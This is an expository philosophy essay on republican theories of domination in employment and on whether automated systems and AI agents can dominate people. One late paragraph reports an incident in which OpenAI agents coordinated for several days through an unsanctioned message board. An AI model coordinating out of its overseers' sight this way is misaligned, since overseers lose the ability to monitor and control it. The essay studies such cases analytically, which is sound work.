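*A Political and Economic Case for the Democratic Enterprise* (Bowles and Gintis 1993) sets out the standard argument for this conclusion before rejecting it. Suppose a worker in a perfectly competitive market has a job that is better than anything else the worker could get. Someone equally able who has only the worse alternative would offer to do the job on slightly worse terms. Such offers would continue until the job was worth no more than the next best alternative, so the worker would lose nothing by being dismissed and the threat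 of dismissal would have no force.

### Why dismissal hurts

The standard argument assumes that courts can enforce the whole contract at no cost. Bowles and Gintis think this is false of employment, and they base their answer on what a labour contract leaves out.

1. A contract can fix hours and pay, but it can't fix how hard or how carefully someone works, because nobody can measure effort well enough to prove a shortfall in court.
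2. Effort beyond some minimum is unpleasant for the worker and valuable to the employer, so the employer needs some other way to get it.
3. The employer therefore offers to renew the job only if the work is satisfactory. This threat works only if the worker has something to lose.
4. So the employer pays more than the reservation wage, which is the wage at which the worker would not mind losing the job. It is profitable to keep raising pay until the extra effort is no longer worth the extra wages.
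5. Other employers do the same, and at these wages more people want jobs than can find them.

The rival who offers to work for less no longer undermines the threat, because the employer would gain nothing by accepting the offer. At a lower wage, the rival would have less to lose and so less reason to work hard.

Bowles and Gintis accept that the threat of dismissal would not motivate people who didn't care about money, or who would work as hard as they could anyway. They doubt that this is true of many jobs, and they point out that firms pay supervisors, which would be a waste if nothing could change how hard people worked.

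Bowles and Gintis define power as a one-sided ability to get one's way through penalties, a definition Bowles repeated in 1998. Employers have this ability. A worker can harm an employer by quitting or even by burning down the factory, but can't use the threat of doing so to get a higher wage. Carrying out the threat would leave the worker worse off too, and the employer can hire one of the unemployed instead. Workers who make threats together may be in a stronger position, but Bowles and Gintis don't model that case.

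Bowles and Gintis argue that the employer having to pay more than the reservation wage doesn't mean the worker has power too. In their account, the employer pays extra because it can't dictate effort, and the worker can't use this as a threat to get anything else.

This doesn't yet show that employers dominate workers, because the definition doesn't mention checks. But owners can't fully control their managers, and a manager who can threaten dismissal to get more effort can use the same threat for other purposes, such as sexual harassment. Employers' power can also extend to workers' lives outside work. In the early twentieth century, Ford paid its workers only if they kept their homes clean, didn't drink and didn't take in lodgers, and its supervisors made unannounced visits to check. Cetty's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government’* takes this example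 from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who describes employers as private governments because they don't have to answer to the people they govern.

### The price of losing a job

The more a worker would lose by being dismissed, the more power the threat of dismissal gives the employer. Suppose a job is worth 600 a week to a worker, after subtracting an amount for the unpleasantness of the work. Without it the worker would have 350 a week, and finding an equally good job would take 20 weeks. Dismissal then costs the worker (600 − 350) × 20 = 5,000. This loss would be smaller if unemployment benefits were higher or if more job openings shortened the search.

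| Situation | Weekly loss | Weeks | Cost of dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 250 | 20 | 5,000 |
| Higher benefits: 450 a week out of work | 150 | 20 | 3,000 |
| More openings | 250 | 10 | 2,500 |
| Higher benefits and more openings | 150 | 10 | 1,500 |
| Fewer openings | 250 | 40 | 10,000 |
| The next job is worth only 550, counting two years in all | 250, then 50 | 20, then 84 | 9,200 |

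The last row follows the method in CORE Econ's *Counting the cost of job loss*, part of an economics textbook. Its imaginary employee, Maria, values her job at $10 an hour after subtracting the burden of effort, unemployment at $6 and her likely next job at $9. She works 35 hours a week, expects to search for 44 weeks, and looks three years ahead. Losing her job would cost her $10,080, including $3,920 because her next job would be worth less to her.

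The effect of higher benefits may not last. Bowles and Gintis expect employers to respond by raising wages, because employers still need workers to have something to lose. In the starting case, if benefits rose to 450 a week and every employer then made its jobs worth 700, workers would be better off, but dismissal would cost them 5,000 again and they would fear it as much as before.

This figure has two faults as a measure of domination. It rises when one employer pays more than the others, so by this measure a firm could dominate its workers less by cutting their wages. O'Shea would avoid this by considering only what people need to live as equal citizens. He describes an ambitious, wealthy lawyer who fawns over her senior colleagues because they could make her a partner, and he regards her dependence as corrupting but not as domination. The figure also doesn't reflect who controls the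 dismissal. A tribunal that reliably overturned unfair dismissals might remove much of the employer's discretion while leaving the cost at 5,000.

### What surveys show about the cost

Recent evidence suggests that losing a job often costs about this much. The Institute for Fiscal Studies used anonymised British bank transactions to follow more than 10,000 job losses between 2018 and 2023. People who claimed unemployment benefits had been earning about £1,800 a month after tax. When they lost their jobs, their benefits rose by about £600 a month, so their income fell by about £1,200, and they cut their spending by about £550. At that rate, 20 weeks out of work would cost about £5,500 in income.

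The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) uses a January 2026 household survey to count people who had lost jobs in the previous three calendar years because their employer closed or moved, abolished their position or had too little work for them. Of the 3.3 million who had held their jobs for at least three years, 66.1% were working again, 18.3% were unemployed and the rest had left the labour force. The share back in work was 72.9% among those aged 25 to 54 and 57.3% among those aged 55 to 64. Of those who had moved from one full-time job to another, about 49% were earning at least as much as before, compared with about 62% in the survey two years earlier.

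Workers' expectations also matter, since the effect of a threat depends on what they expect to happen. The New York Fed's *Labor Market Expectations Deteriorate as Job Finding Expectations Reach Series Low* (2026) reports that in December 2025 American households were more pessimistic about finding a new job than at any earlier point in its survey. The New York Fed's *Medium-Term Inflation Expectations Tick Down; Unemployment Expectations Deteriorate* (2026) reports that in August 2026 households had become less worried about losing a job but more pessimistic about finding one.

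The British and American job-loss figures cover people who lost their jobs, not people who quit. Someone who plans to quit can look for another job first and may lose very little, but someone who must obey an order today or be dismissed has no time to look. The figures are therefore a better guide to the force of an employer's threat than to what a worker loses by a well-planned departure. They also vary too much from person to person to show that workers in general lose little by quitting, or that quitting ruins them.

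### Whether competition can remove domination

If domination at work depends on the cost of leaving, the natural remedy is to lower that cost. Taylor (2013) argues in *Market Freedom as Antipower* that republicans should welcome competitive markets for the same reason that they welcome the rule of law. The opposite extreme is a town with one employer, such as Taylor's example of Butte, Montana, where the Anaconda Copper Mining Company dominated the labour market. Workers with nowhere else to go have to put up with whatever the managers do. If workers could move freely among many employers, an employer who mistreated them would lose them to a competitor. Taylor quotes Lovett's view that in a theoretically perfect market entry and exit would cost nothing, so nobody would depend on anyone else and there would be no domination.

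Managers would still give orders under Taylor's proposals, but he compares accepting a job to ordering the chef's choice in a sushi restaurant. A diner who could easily have eaten elsewhere is not at the chef's mercy. To give workers similar freedom, he proposes breaking up employers' cartels, paying people to move to where the jobs are, and giving them capital grants or an unconditional basic income. He would also let employers dismiss people without giving a reason, because he thinks job protection and strong unions make labour markets less competitive.

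Bowles and Gintis give a reason to doubt that competition can eliminate exit costs. Employers in their model already compete with one another, yet each still finds it profitable to pay enough that dismissal would leave a worker worse off. CORE Econ's *Conclusion* considers what would happen if everyone who wanted a job could get one immediately. Losing a job would cost almost nothing, so workers in the model would have no reason to work. Firms would then produce nothing and shut down, and unemployment would return. So Taylor's policies could reduce the 5,000, perhaps by a lot, but probably not to zero. If any exit cost amounted to domination, almost every employee would be dominated. An exit-cost test therefore needs a threshold, and it is hard to see how to set one without deciding what people can reasonably have to put up with.

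The alternative is to leave the cost of losing a job unchanged and change who controls the threat of dismissal. Bowles and Gintis propose that workers elect the people who run their firm. The firm might still have managers and supervisors, and even dismiss people for poor work, but the managers would answer to the workers. Taylor accepts that giving workers a say may be the best protection where competition isn't feasible, but he worries that the regulators or unions who provide it could become dominators themselves. Pettit's account of control allows either approach, as long as the protection doesn't depend on the employer's goodwill.

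### Having to work for somebody

Alex Gourevitch has revived the ideas of the "labor republicans", a nineteenth-century American movement that objected to wage labour itself. Its members thought workers were unfree before meeting any particular employer. Bryan (2022) explains in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* that Gourevitch traces this unfreedom to the ownership of land, tools and factories. People who own none of these have "no reasonable alternative" to selling their labour to somebody who does.

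Gourevitch's claim could be true even if leaving any one employer cost nothing, because it concerns the cost of having no employer at all. Taylor's test measures the cost of leaving one employer. Suppose the worker in the earlier example could always find an equally good job the next day. Leaving one employer would then cost nothing, but staying out of employment would still cost 250 a week, or 13,000 a year, and far more without benefits.

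O’Shea agrees with much of this but thinks the word "reasonable" is too vague. It is unclear whether someone has a reasonable alternative if they could start a business that might go bankrupt, or if a rich spouse would pay for a career break. Bryan draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who held that an alternative is unacceptable if it is both worse than the option chosen and particularly bad. Serena Olsaretti suggests that giving up a basic need is bad enough to meet the second condition. These standards settle the case of someone who must work or starve, but not O’Shea’s cases.

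Bryan also argues that reasonable alternatives are not enough. He thinks the test is whether people need someone else's cooperation or permission to produce anything, which can happen outside the labour market too. For example, a weaver might own a loom and have a modest basic income, but be able to get yarn from only one merchant. The weaver has productive property and an alternative to wage labour, but still can't weave unless the merchant agrees. It is hard for such a criterion to distinguish this dependence from ordinary cooperation, since a violinist can't play a symphony alone either.

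Pettit argues that an employer who doesn't offer someone a job normally hasn't interfered with them, because a job offer adds an option and withholding it takes nothing away. He makes an exception for a case like a pharmacist who refuses to sell urgently needed medicine, because the refusal leaves the patient worse off than people in that society normally expect to be. O'Shea replies that people disagree fiercely about what is normal at work. In the film *Two Days, One Night*, a boss insists that not renewing a man's contract is different from laying him off, and a worker answers that it is the same thing. Worse, if local custom sets the standard, employers could stop dominating people just by getting everyone used to insecure work.

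O'Shea therefore drops interference from the definition. On his account, A dominates B to the extent that A can arbitrarily decide whether B has what B needs to function as an equal citizen, including food and shelter, a life without shame and the ability to take part in politics. A set of employers can hold this power together even if they have never coordinated, because a worker's livelihood may depend on at least one of them hiring that worker.

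All the bakers in a town could refuse to sell me bread, but they don't dominate me, because they haven't organised against me and each of them wants my money. On Lovett and Pettit's account, employers who share a blacklist could dominate a worker together, but employers who merely happen to make similar decisions could not. O'Shea's best answer is that employers can impose some demands without coordinating. If every local warehouse has its own reasons to insist on the same exhausting pace, workers can't escape it by changing bosses. That is a serious complaint, although a republican could still say that each worker's current boss dominates them because the other bosses are so similar.

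### Exploitation as a kind of domination

Vrousalis (2019), in *How exploiters dominate*, also thinks competition leaves workers dominated. In his main example, B lies at the bottom of a pit in the desert. A offers to pull B out if B will work for A for $2 a day for life. C offers the same for $1 a day, and B accepts A's offer. B has agreed, is better off and had two bidders to choose from, but A still seems to be exploiting B.

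Vrousalis defines exploitation as "domination for self-enrichment". It requires an unequal exchange of labour, in which A receives more labour than A gives and B gives more than B receives. If B works eight hours a day and the wage buys goods that took three hours to make, B gives five more hours than B receives. Because people can give their labour away freely, an unequal exchange counts as exploitation only if it results from A's domination of B. Domination can also occur without exploitation, as when a rich employer dominates a servant for life but the servant receives more labour, in the form of goods, than the servant gives.

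Vrousalis, unlike Pettit, holds that a dominator gets people to treat the dominator's power itself as their reason for acting. A doctor also has power over a patient, but when things go well the patient takes the medicine because it works. Vrousalis gives the example of a boss who tells a cook to make an omelette with mushrooms instead of tomatoes. Under capitalism, the cook complies because the boss can raise the cook's pay or fire them. In an imaginary economy where taxes equalised incomes after production, the cook would learn from the same instruction only that tomatoes were scarcer.

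Vrousalis thinks capitalism makes workers choose between dominated work and no work. He argues that this would be true even if everybody could find a job, because people without property would still have to work for people with it. In his view, Bowles and Gintis fail to distinguish between the power that comes from imperfect markets and the power that comes from wealth.

The pit case is persuasive, but B is desperate. Somebody with ample savings who takes a dull job for the money also obeys because the boss pays, and it would be odd to say the boss dominates them. Vrousalis can exclude this case because he assumes the workers have no other way to get what they need to live. But then his account depends on workers lacking a decent alternative, and he faces Gourevitch's difficulty of deciding what counts as one.

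### Whether the market itself dominates

Employers are under pressure too. A baker who shortens the night shift may go out of business if other bakers don't do the same. This pressure is central to the political theorist William Clare Roberts's reading of Marx, which he explained in *Dismantling Domination*, an interview with Polychroniou. Earlier radicals thought of capitalists as monopolists backed by the government. According to Roberts, Marx saw that capitalists also depend on the market, and that others will replace them if they don't act as it requires. Everyone's livelihood depends on the decisions of many other people, which nobody can predict or control. Roberts calls this "impersonal domination" and thinks it shapes the more personal kinds.

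In another reading of Marx, *The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations* (Mau 2021) argues that capital has an economic power that can't be reduced to violence or ideology. *Impersonal Domination in Marx's Capital* distinguishes the capitalist class's domination of workers from domination by the market. The distinction matters because if the market dominates owners and workers alike, its domination can't explain why being a worker is worse.

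The usual reply is that only agents dominate. Pettit accepts that laws and economic arrangements often explain why some people have power over others, but he says the people are the ones who dominate. Vrousalis agrees in *The Capitalist Cage*, and compares social structures to the roof of a cathedral. The roof steadies the walls so that they can support one another, but it is not itself a wall. Similarly, states and market norms enable capitalists to dominate workers, but the capitalists are the ones who dominate.

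Vrousalis also argues that people can hold power together without a common plan. He imagines a prison with 990 prisoners and 10 guards, in which a few prisoners manage to become guards over the years. Nobody decides how many guards there should be, and each guard keeps order out of self-interest, but the guards still have power over the prisoners. So even if nobody designed capitalism, some people may still dominate others under it.

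Taylor starts from the same fact as Roberts but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that because nobody can set prices in a perfectly competitive market, prices don't subject anyone to another person's will. He admits that some readers will find it absurd to call people free because they are powerless over something so important. He answers that citizens can choose to have markets, much as they can choose to allocate school places by lottery, and can supervise the results.

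Roberts has a good reply to the charge that he treats the market like bad weather, since a fall in demand consists of human decisions and different laws might have prevented it. But a customer who buys cheaper bread does not have the baker at their mercy, and it is hard to see how thousands of such customers together dominate the baker. The baker's complaint makes more sense when directed at the people who could change the market's rules and choose not to. On a theory like Pettit's, that is a complaint against the state, and whether it concerns domination depends on whether citizens control the state.

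### Domination without a human dominator

Of these accounts, only Roberts's and Mau's could describe domination without a dominating agent, though some status-based accounts of systemic domination can too. For Lovett and Taylor, a worker who depends on nobody in particular is free. O'Shea allows the dominators to be many and uncoordinated, but they must still be agents. The owners in Gourevitch's theory and the people whose permission matters in Bryan's must also be agents. Vrousalis allows norms to support domination but still requires a dominator disposed to use power over others.

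However, an agent doesn't have to be human. On Bowles and Gintis's definition, a company could have power over workers, and so could software that managed them, if it had aims of its own. Roberts's account doesn't require aims. He describes a market made up of human decisions, but people's livelihoods would be just as far outside their control if trading programs with no aims made most of those decisions.

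## Deciding whether the machine or the people behind it dominate

When a computer program stops someone's benefits or cuts their pay, it isn't obvious whom they should blame. On a theory like Pettit's, the answer depends on three questions, which it helps to ask in order.

1. Does the system act on purpose? If not, it isn't an agent and can't dominate anyone, so the next two questions apply only to the people and organisations that run it.
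2. Does it, or do they, have the power to interfere in someone's choices?
3. Who can check that power? A switch that turns the system off is a check, but it may be in the wrong hands.

Even if the system acts on purpose, the people in charge of it may still be dominating someone. On a plantation, an overseer who can treat the slaves as he likes dominates them, and so does the owner who appointed him. A machine and the company that runs it could likewise both dominate the same people.

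Two imaginary systems in a benefits office illustrate the question. Either can leave a claimant without money for rent. The first is a fixed-rule program whose only function is to stop a claimant's payments whenever their declared income is above a limit. The second is an AI agent of the kind available in 2026, which can pursue a goal through many steps without waiting for instructions. Staff have told it to reduce overpayments, and it works out for itself which records to search, whom to question and whose payments to suspend while it investigates.

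### The argument for automating officials

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that automated government can make people freer, in the republican sense, than government by human officials. They define "rule by automation" as any system that replaces human discretion in administering or enforcing the law, or in judging cases under it. Examples include a camera that tickets drivers who run red lights and a program that decides who gets bail.

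Republicans value the rule of law because it stops officials from doing as they like, but officials still have to interpret the law to apply it. If the police may search anyone they reasonably suspect, an officer has to decide what is suspicious, and the authorities will often defer to that decision. Pettit thinks such discretion is harmless under certain conditions. People must be able to contest decisions and have abuses punished, and they must have good grounds, by local standards, for trusting the official. Citizens must also have equal influence over the laws that bind the official, and those laws must rest on reasons that everyone can accept. Sparks and Jayaram answer that an officer who meets all these conditions can still decide whether to search you. You may have no reason to suspect ill will, but republicans object to depending on another person's will even when it is good.

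Pettit might reply that somebody has to have this discretion, because citizens could dominate one another if nobody enforced the law. Sparks and Jayaram think a machine could do the job instead. A program has no will or intentions, so on Pettit's definition it can't dominate anyone. It applies the same standard to every case, so people who know the standard can plan around its decisions. Nobody needs to please it, because it has no moods and doesn't notice whether people show it respect.

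Suppose the fixed-rule program replaces a caseworker who used to decide which claimants to excuse for late forms. Claimants no longer have to charm her, which is a gain, but they have also lost someone who could make an exception for a person in hospital. Sparks and Jayaram don't deny that discretion can lead to better decisions in some cases, but they think this is separate from domination.

### Whether the program only passes on someone's will

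One objection is that the program is a tool of the people who designed it or ordered its use. Sparks and Jayaram compare this to "rule by law", in which lawmakers use laws as instruments of their own power. They reply that the people in charge must still set their criteria in advance, so their will doesn't decide each case separately. Lovett saw the same benefit in making a privileged group publish its rules. The benefit is limited in the same way here, since a program could enforce apartheid very consistently.

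Sparks and Jayaram accept that most republicans will want more than this. They therefore describe three conditions under which a system would not transmit anyone's private will. The people's representatives would have to introduce it, citizens would have to be able to contest its decisions, and it could give weight only to factors that everyone can accept. A bank's program for approving loans may well fail all three conditions, in which case it applies the bankers' will to the customers. A public benefits program could in principle meet them.

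The condition about contesting decisions is a problem for the argument, because an appeal to a human brings back human discretion. Sparks and Jayaram suggest automating the appeals too. They add that automating only the first decision would still help, since a decision can do damage before anyone reverses it. Automating the appeals seems unwise, because people often appeal when the rule wasn't written with their situation in mind, and a second program applying the same rule would fail in the same way.

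Müller's more basic objection, in *Political Equality and Algorithmic Rule* (2023), is that algorithmic rule limits how some people can use power over others, but whoever deploys the algorithms still has that power. In the benefits office, the caseworkers lose their discretion, but the head of the department still sets the income limit. She may even gain power, because a caseworker who thought a new rule was cruel could delay applying it, and the program can't. Sparks and Jayaram's argument leaves out that officials' discretion is sometimes a check on the people above them.

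### Domination without a will

The second objection that Sparks and Jayaram consider comes from people who think domination is about status. Gädeke's systemic domination requires no dominator, and the legal theorist Vincent Chiao says the law of slavery is objectionable because it declares the slave inferior to the master, not because it exposes the slave to interference. If they are right, taking the human will out of a decision needn't improve it, because a program that applied the rules of a caste system would still assign people to a lower caste.

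Sparks and Jayaram reply that people who care about equal status have their own reasons to welcome automation. An official who twists a rule for private ends is claiming a kind of superiority over the citizens who have to follow it. A program may misinterpret a rule, but it can't do so in bad faith, because it has no other ends to serve. They also borrow Kolodny's idea that inherited laws have an advantage because the dead can't be anyone's social superiors. Sparks and Jayaram think machines can't be either.

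This reply works well against the complaint that officials place themselves above citizens, but much less well when the rule itself treats a group as inferior. Sparks and Jayaram mention that automated systems might reinforce biases. A program that learned from past decisions to trust claimants from certain districts less would keep doing so even if nobody acted in bad faith.

### Nobody to resent

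Sparks and Jayaram end with a doubt about their own proposal. They suspect that anybody who imagines a machine sending them to prison will feel uneasy, even if the sentence is just, and they consider whether the lack of role reversal explains this. Republicans have traditionally wanted decision-makers to be subject to their own decisions. A machine never will be, but judges rarely stand trial either. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson think it is enough that the judge and the accused could have been in each other's places. Against this, Sparks and Jayaram imagine a society that picks its lifelong rulers at random in childhood, where anyone could have been a ruler but the rulers' decisions would hardly seem democratic.

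Sparks and Jayaram themselves suggest that officials judge us and we judge them back. We can blame or resent an official who treats us badly, and the official is likely to feel it. We can criticise a program, but resenting it makes no sense. We can still blame the designer, but the further the designer is from the decision, the easier it is to say that nobody could have foreseen it. Sparks and Jayaram aren't sure how much this matters. Emotional give and take is essential to a marriage, but it may not be essential to a society, where being able to complain is perhaps enough.

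Whether it makes sense to resent a machine seems important for judging domination, because domination is supposed to give people a reason for resentment. If a program stops my rent money and resenting the program makes no sense, then either my complaint is about something other than domination or I should resent someone behind the program.

### Testing the claim that machines have no will

Sparks and Jayaram acknowledge in a footnote that people could sensibly resent a highly advanced AI with "something equivalent to a will". They considered this remote from their concerns in 2022, but it is less remote now, so the claim that automated systems are not agents needs a test.

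List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes a test for agency. We should ask whether the best explanation of what a system does treats it as an intentional agent, one that pursues goals in light of its beliefs. This doesn't require finding anything mysterious inside the machine. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called this way of explaining things "the intentional stance". List treats being explicable in this way as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

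For free will, List also requires that the system has alternatives to choose between, and that its beliefs and goals control what it does. They control an action if the system would still have done it in similar circumstances with those beliefs and goals, but would not have done it without them. A republican needs something like these conditions too, because a thing that could never do otherwise has no power to use at will. Computer programs are often deterministic, but List argues that a computer can still have alternatives, because these only have to exist at the level at which we describe its beliefs and goals. A description at that level leaves out most of the details of the hardware, so it can be compatible with more than one next step even if the full details are not.

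Critics call a language model a "stochastic parrot" that produces text statistically fitting what came before and holds no stable beliefs. It may, for example, give different users inconsistent answers. List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's reply that accurate beliefs might be very useful for predicting text, so a system trained only to predict could develop them. Whether it has is mostly an empirical question. Another objection is that the machine is just a mechanism. But a person described cell by cell is also a mechanism, and we don't conclude that people never act on purpose.

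Of the two systems in the benefits office, only the AI agent is easier to predict if we think of it as having a goal. Anyone who knows the fixed-rule program's income limit can predict everything it will do, so saying that it wants to save public money adds nothing. If a claimant hid income in a second bank account, something that wanted to save money would look for it, but the program only reads the form. The AI agent might well look for the hidden income. If one database were unavailable, it would try another, and the simplest way to predict this is to know what it is trying to achieve.

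### Degrees of agency

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung thinks a simple yes or no to whether a system is an agent leaves out too much, and describes agency along five dimensions. A system can be high on one dimension and low on another, so it may not make sense to ask which of two systems is more of an agent overall. The verdicts in the table come from applying Dung's descriptions to the benefits office.

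| Dimension | What it involves | Fixed-rule program | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking some state of affairs in many situations, despite disturbances | None | Yes |
| Autonomy | Starting its own activity and learning from the world | Hardly any | Considerable, although staff chose its goal |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world in pursuit of goals without a person's help | None, since it has no goals | High if it can suspend payments itself |
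| Planning | Taking steps now because they will be useful later | None | Yes |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and reflecting on its reasons | None | Disputed |

Dung thinks it can be very helpful to describe a chess engine as trying to capture the queen, but no help to describe a pocket calculator as aiming at correct answers, because the calculator doesn't keep seeking anything. The fixed-rule program is like the calculator. When Dung wrote, ChatGPT acted only after someone prompted it, and language models without additions could produce only text. An AI agent that operates other software for many steps after one instruction has much more autonomy and efficacy than those systems did.

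Not every dimension of agency matters for domination. Dung's account of acting for reasons includes the ability to reflect on them and to approve or reject them. A slaveholder who had never reflected on anything would still be a master, so a machine doesn't seem to need this ability to dominate people. Efficacy bears more on whether a machine has power than on whether it is an agent. Dung notes that people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, are agents although they can do very little unaided. An AI agent that only recommended suspensions to a clerk would have little efficacy in Dung's sense, but if the clerk approved everything, claimants would be no better protected than if the AI agent issued the suspensions itself.

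*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an outside researcher and staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concerns an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated for several days through an unsanctioned message board. Behaviour like this is hard to explain without mentioning what the agents were trying to do. The incident also suggests that a dominating machine might be a team of agents, since Pettit counts even fairly loose teams as group agents.

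### What the machine knows, and who can stop it

In his 2026 paper, Pettit requires a dominating agent to be aware of its power to interfere, which rules out a visitor who doesn't know there is a gun in their bag. It is less clear what would count as this awareness in a machine.

On a reasonable reading in the spirit of List's account, a system knows it can do something if it correctly represents that ability and the representation guides its behaviour. It needn't have any feeling of mastery. The AI agent meets this condition if it considers suspending a payment, compares that with writing the claimant a letter, and picks one. The fixed-rule program doesn't meet it, because it stops payments without representing its ability to do so.

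Some cases are harder to decide. Suppose a file that the AI agent hasn't opened contains a password that would let it cancel housing benefit as well. By Pettit's condition, the agent doesn't have that power yet, but it could get it in seconds, so claimants have good reason to want the file moved. Or suppose the agent mistakes the live payment records for a practice copy. It can then stop real people's payments without knowing that it can affect anyone. On Pettit's view, the agent would be dangerous to the claimants but wouldn't dominate them. The claimants may still be under the department's power, because the department knows what the agent can do, so keeping its machines ignorant wouldn't necessarily free the department of all blame.

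An agent that knows its power can still be under effective control. If the department watches the AI agent closely and can withdraw its permissions at any moment, the agent can't suspend payments as it likes. But the claimants can't withdraw those permissions themselves. If they have no say over how the department uses its control, they depend on the department's will instead of the machine's. A tribunal that quickly restored wrongly suspended payments would protect them better, whether the agent or the department made the wrong decision.

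### The people who build and use the system

In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) looks for domination among the people behind AI systems in core services such as healthcare and public administration. Maas counts both programmers and the managers who commission a system as developers. Users are the organisations that deploy the system, and end-users are the people it makes decisions about. If a bank uses a program to assess loans, the bank is the user and the applicants are the end-users, though they may never see the program.

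Maas takes the idea that dependence creates power from the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi. If I need you to do something before I can reach my goal, you have power over me, because you can decide whether I reach it. A loan applicant depends on the developers and the bank in this way. For this to be domination, the power must also be unaccountable, and Maas describes three ways that can happen.

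The first is that developers and users make the important decisions, such as which data to use and how many errors to tolerate. The second is that some systems are so opaque that nobody can trace a bad decision to the person who should answer for it. The third is that the surrounding society strengthens the people who shape a system and weakens everyone else's ability to challenge them. In the benefits office, the department decides how many wrongful suspensions are acceptable, and the staff can't explain a suspension when a claimant asks. The department can buy whatever software it likes, and the claimant can't afford a lawyer to challenge the decision.

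One of these routes, opacity, removes a check on power that somebody already has. It doesn't give anyone power by itself, since a broken washing machine can be opaque too. Maas's category of developers is also rather broad. A company that can alter the system with an update has power over claimants now. A programmer who sold the software years ago and can no longer change it has no such power, though they may have wronged claimants by being careless.

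The dissertation proposes a legal requirement to consult the people a system will affect. An independent party would advise on whom to consult and check what the developers did with the answers. The EU's AI Act mentions involving outsiders only "when relevant" or "where appropriate", which makes their involvement a poor check on developers because developers and users can decide whether to involve them at all.

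Maas is less clear about who dominates. The dissertation's summary attributes domination to developers, but *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (Maas 2025) describes a relation between the AI and the person subject to it. In a footnote in the dissertation, Maas counts algorithmic systems as agents because they change state depending on whom they interact with. By that standard, a vending machine and the fixed-rule program would also be agents. List's test is better because it depends on whether aims explain what the system does.

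Maas thinks the root of the problem is an economic order that lets innovators release new systems without public control. People's basic liberties increasingly depend on these systems, so Maas concludes that everyone in a modern digital society is dominated. A tyranny can also dominate everyone, so this conclusion doesn't make the definition too easy to meet, as counting potential mobs would. But the conclusion needs evidence that, for each person, some such system has unchecked power over a basic liberty, which weak regulation alone doesn't show.

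### Managers who work through an app

In *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, Muldoon and Raekstad (2022) study people who drive passengers or deliver food through apps. They define algorithmic domination as subjection to a dominating power when an algorithm directly determines how that power operates, without a person having to interpret the algorithm's instructions. The power still belongs to the company's owners and managers, who together form a group agent.

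These bosses control information, assign the work, and reward or punish people for how they do it. Muldoon and Raekstad argue that software extends all these powers. In one study of Uber, the app told drivers a passenger's average rating but not the destination, so they couldn't judge whether a trip was worth taking. Dynamic pricing changes what a job pays from moment to moment, and companies can tailor it to the individual worker. Customers' ratings affect whether drivers keep their accounts, and drivers in another study worried about losing their jobs if their rating fell below 4.7. Some workers have lost their accounts without warning and with no right to contest the decision.

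So replacing a supervisor with a program increases domination here, whereas Sparks and Jayaram expected it to reduce domination. The two arguments are compatible, because the apps fail Sparks and Jayaram's conditions in the same way as the bank's program. Dynamic pricing lacks even the smaller advantage of published rules, since drivers can't find out the pricing rule and the company can change it whenever it likes. The company now has the discretion that supervisors used to have, and can use it on thousands of people at once.

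Muldoon and Raekstad acknowledge that Pettit and Taylor don't think bosses dominate workers protected by a competitive market or a basic income. So what a driver would lose by leaving an app still matters.

If the domination comes from the bosses, similar software should be harmless without them. Muldoon and Raekstad's example is CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery co-operatives with its own app. The app matches couriers to orders and estimates delivery times, much as a commercial app does, but the members can decide its goals together. Christiaens (2024) also recommends worker-owned platforms. Muldoon and Raekstad caution that commercial rivals may undercut the co-operatives, and that managers could come to dominate members who don't use their votes.

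### Feeds and advertisements

*Digital Domination* argues that social media companies dominate their users, even though they don't employ them. The companies' algorithms can influence what users do and believe, and users have few ways to hold anyone accountable. In research that Facebook facilitated, making people's news feeds more positive or negative changed the emotional tone of their own posts. American lawmakers have worried that ByteDance, the Chinese company that owned TikTok, could promote or hide content to harm the United States. The article grants that recent research has eased some fears about how these algorithms affect people, but a republican philosopher can still object to the power to influence people this way, even if nobody has used it.

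Not all of this influence is clearly interference. Pettit counts misrepresenting someone's options as interference, and a platform that hid all the news about one candidate would plausibly be doing that to voters. One of the article's own examples doesn't fit, however. A man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser so that targeted advertisements won't give away his secret, and the article says that the advertising algorithm dominates him. But it also says that unjust interference involves a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices. Nobody is trying to spoil the man's proposal, and nobody at the company need know about it, so he seems to be guarding against an accident rather than domination.

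A clearer example in the article is Elon Musk's decision to comply with Turkish leaders' demands to censor some content on X before an election. A particular person had the power to decide what Turkish users could see, and those users couldn't hold him to account.

Users can delete their accounts, but *Digital Domination* argues that avoiding targeted advertising altogether would mean almost disconnecting from the internet, and that people who leave a platform still live under politicians whom its other users help to elect. Some companies have given users more control. Many platforms have a "Not Interested" button, and Apple lets people ask an app not to track them. These controls are useful, but companies can withdraw them unless a law requires them.

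Some harms of these platforms may not be domination. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, distinguish systems that help some people dominate others from systems that exploit weaknesses in human agency. An app that conditions its users to keep checking it, much as a casino conditions gamblers, can make the users' desires less their own. Rubel, Castro and Pham count this as a loss of freedom even if nobody gains unchecked power over the users.

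### Varoufakis's algorithmic bosses

Varoufakis (Taipei Times, 2025) describes "technofeudal domination" in Amazon's warehouses, where handheld scanners track workers' movements minute by minute and algorithms measure their pace and productivity. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the example, the algorithm can also dismiss workers, usually without appeal. The workers are clearly subject to unchecked power, and the dispute is about who or what holds it.

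On an agent-based account, the answer depends on how the software works. If it only compares scanning times with a target and issues warnings, the times and the target explain everything it does, so it isn't an agent. Amazon, which can change the target at will, is then the agent that dominates the workers. If Amazon instead told an AI agent to raise output and let it decide how to treat each worker, the AI agent might dominate the workers too.

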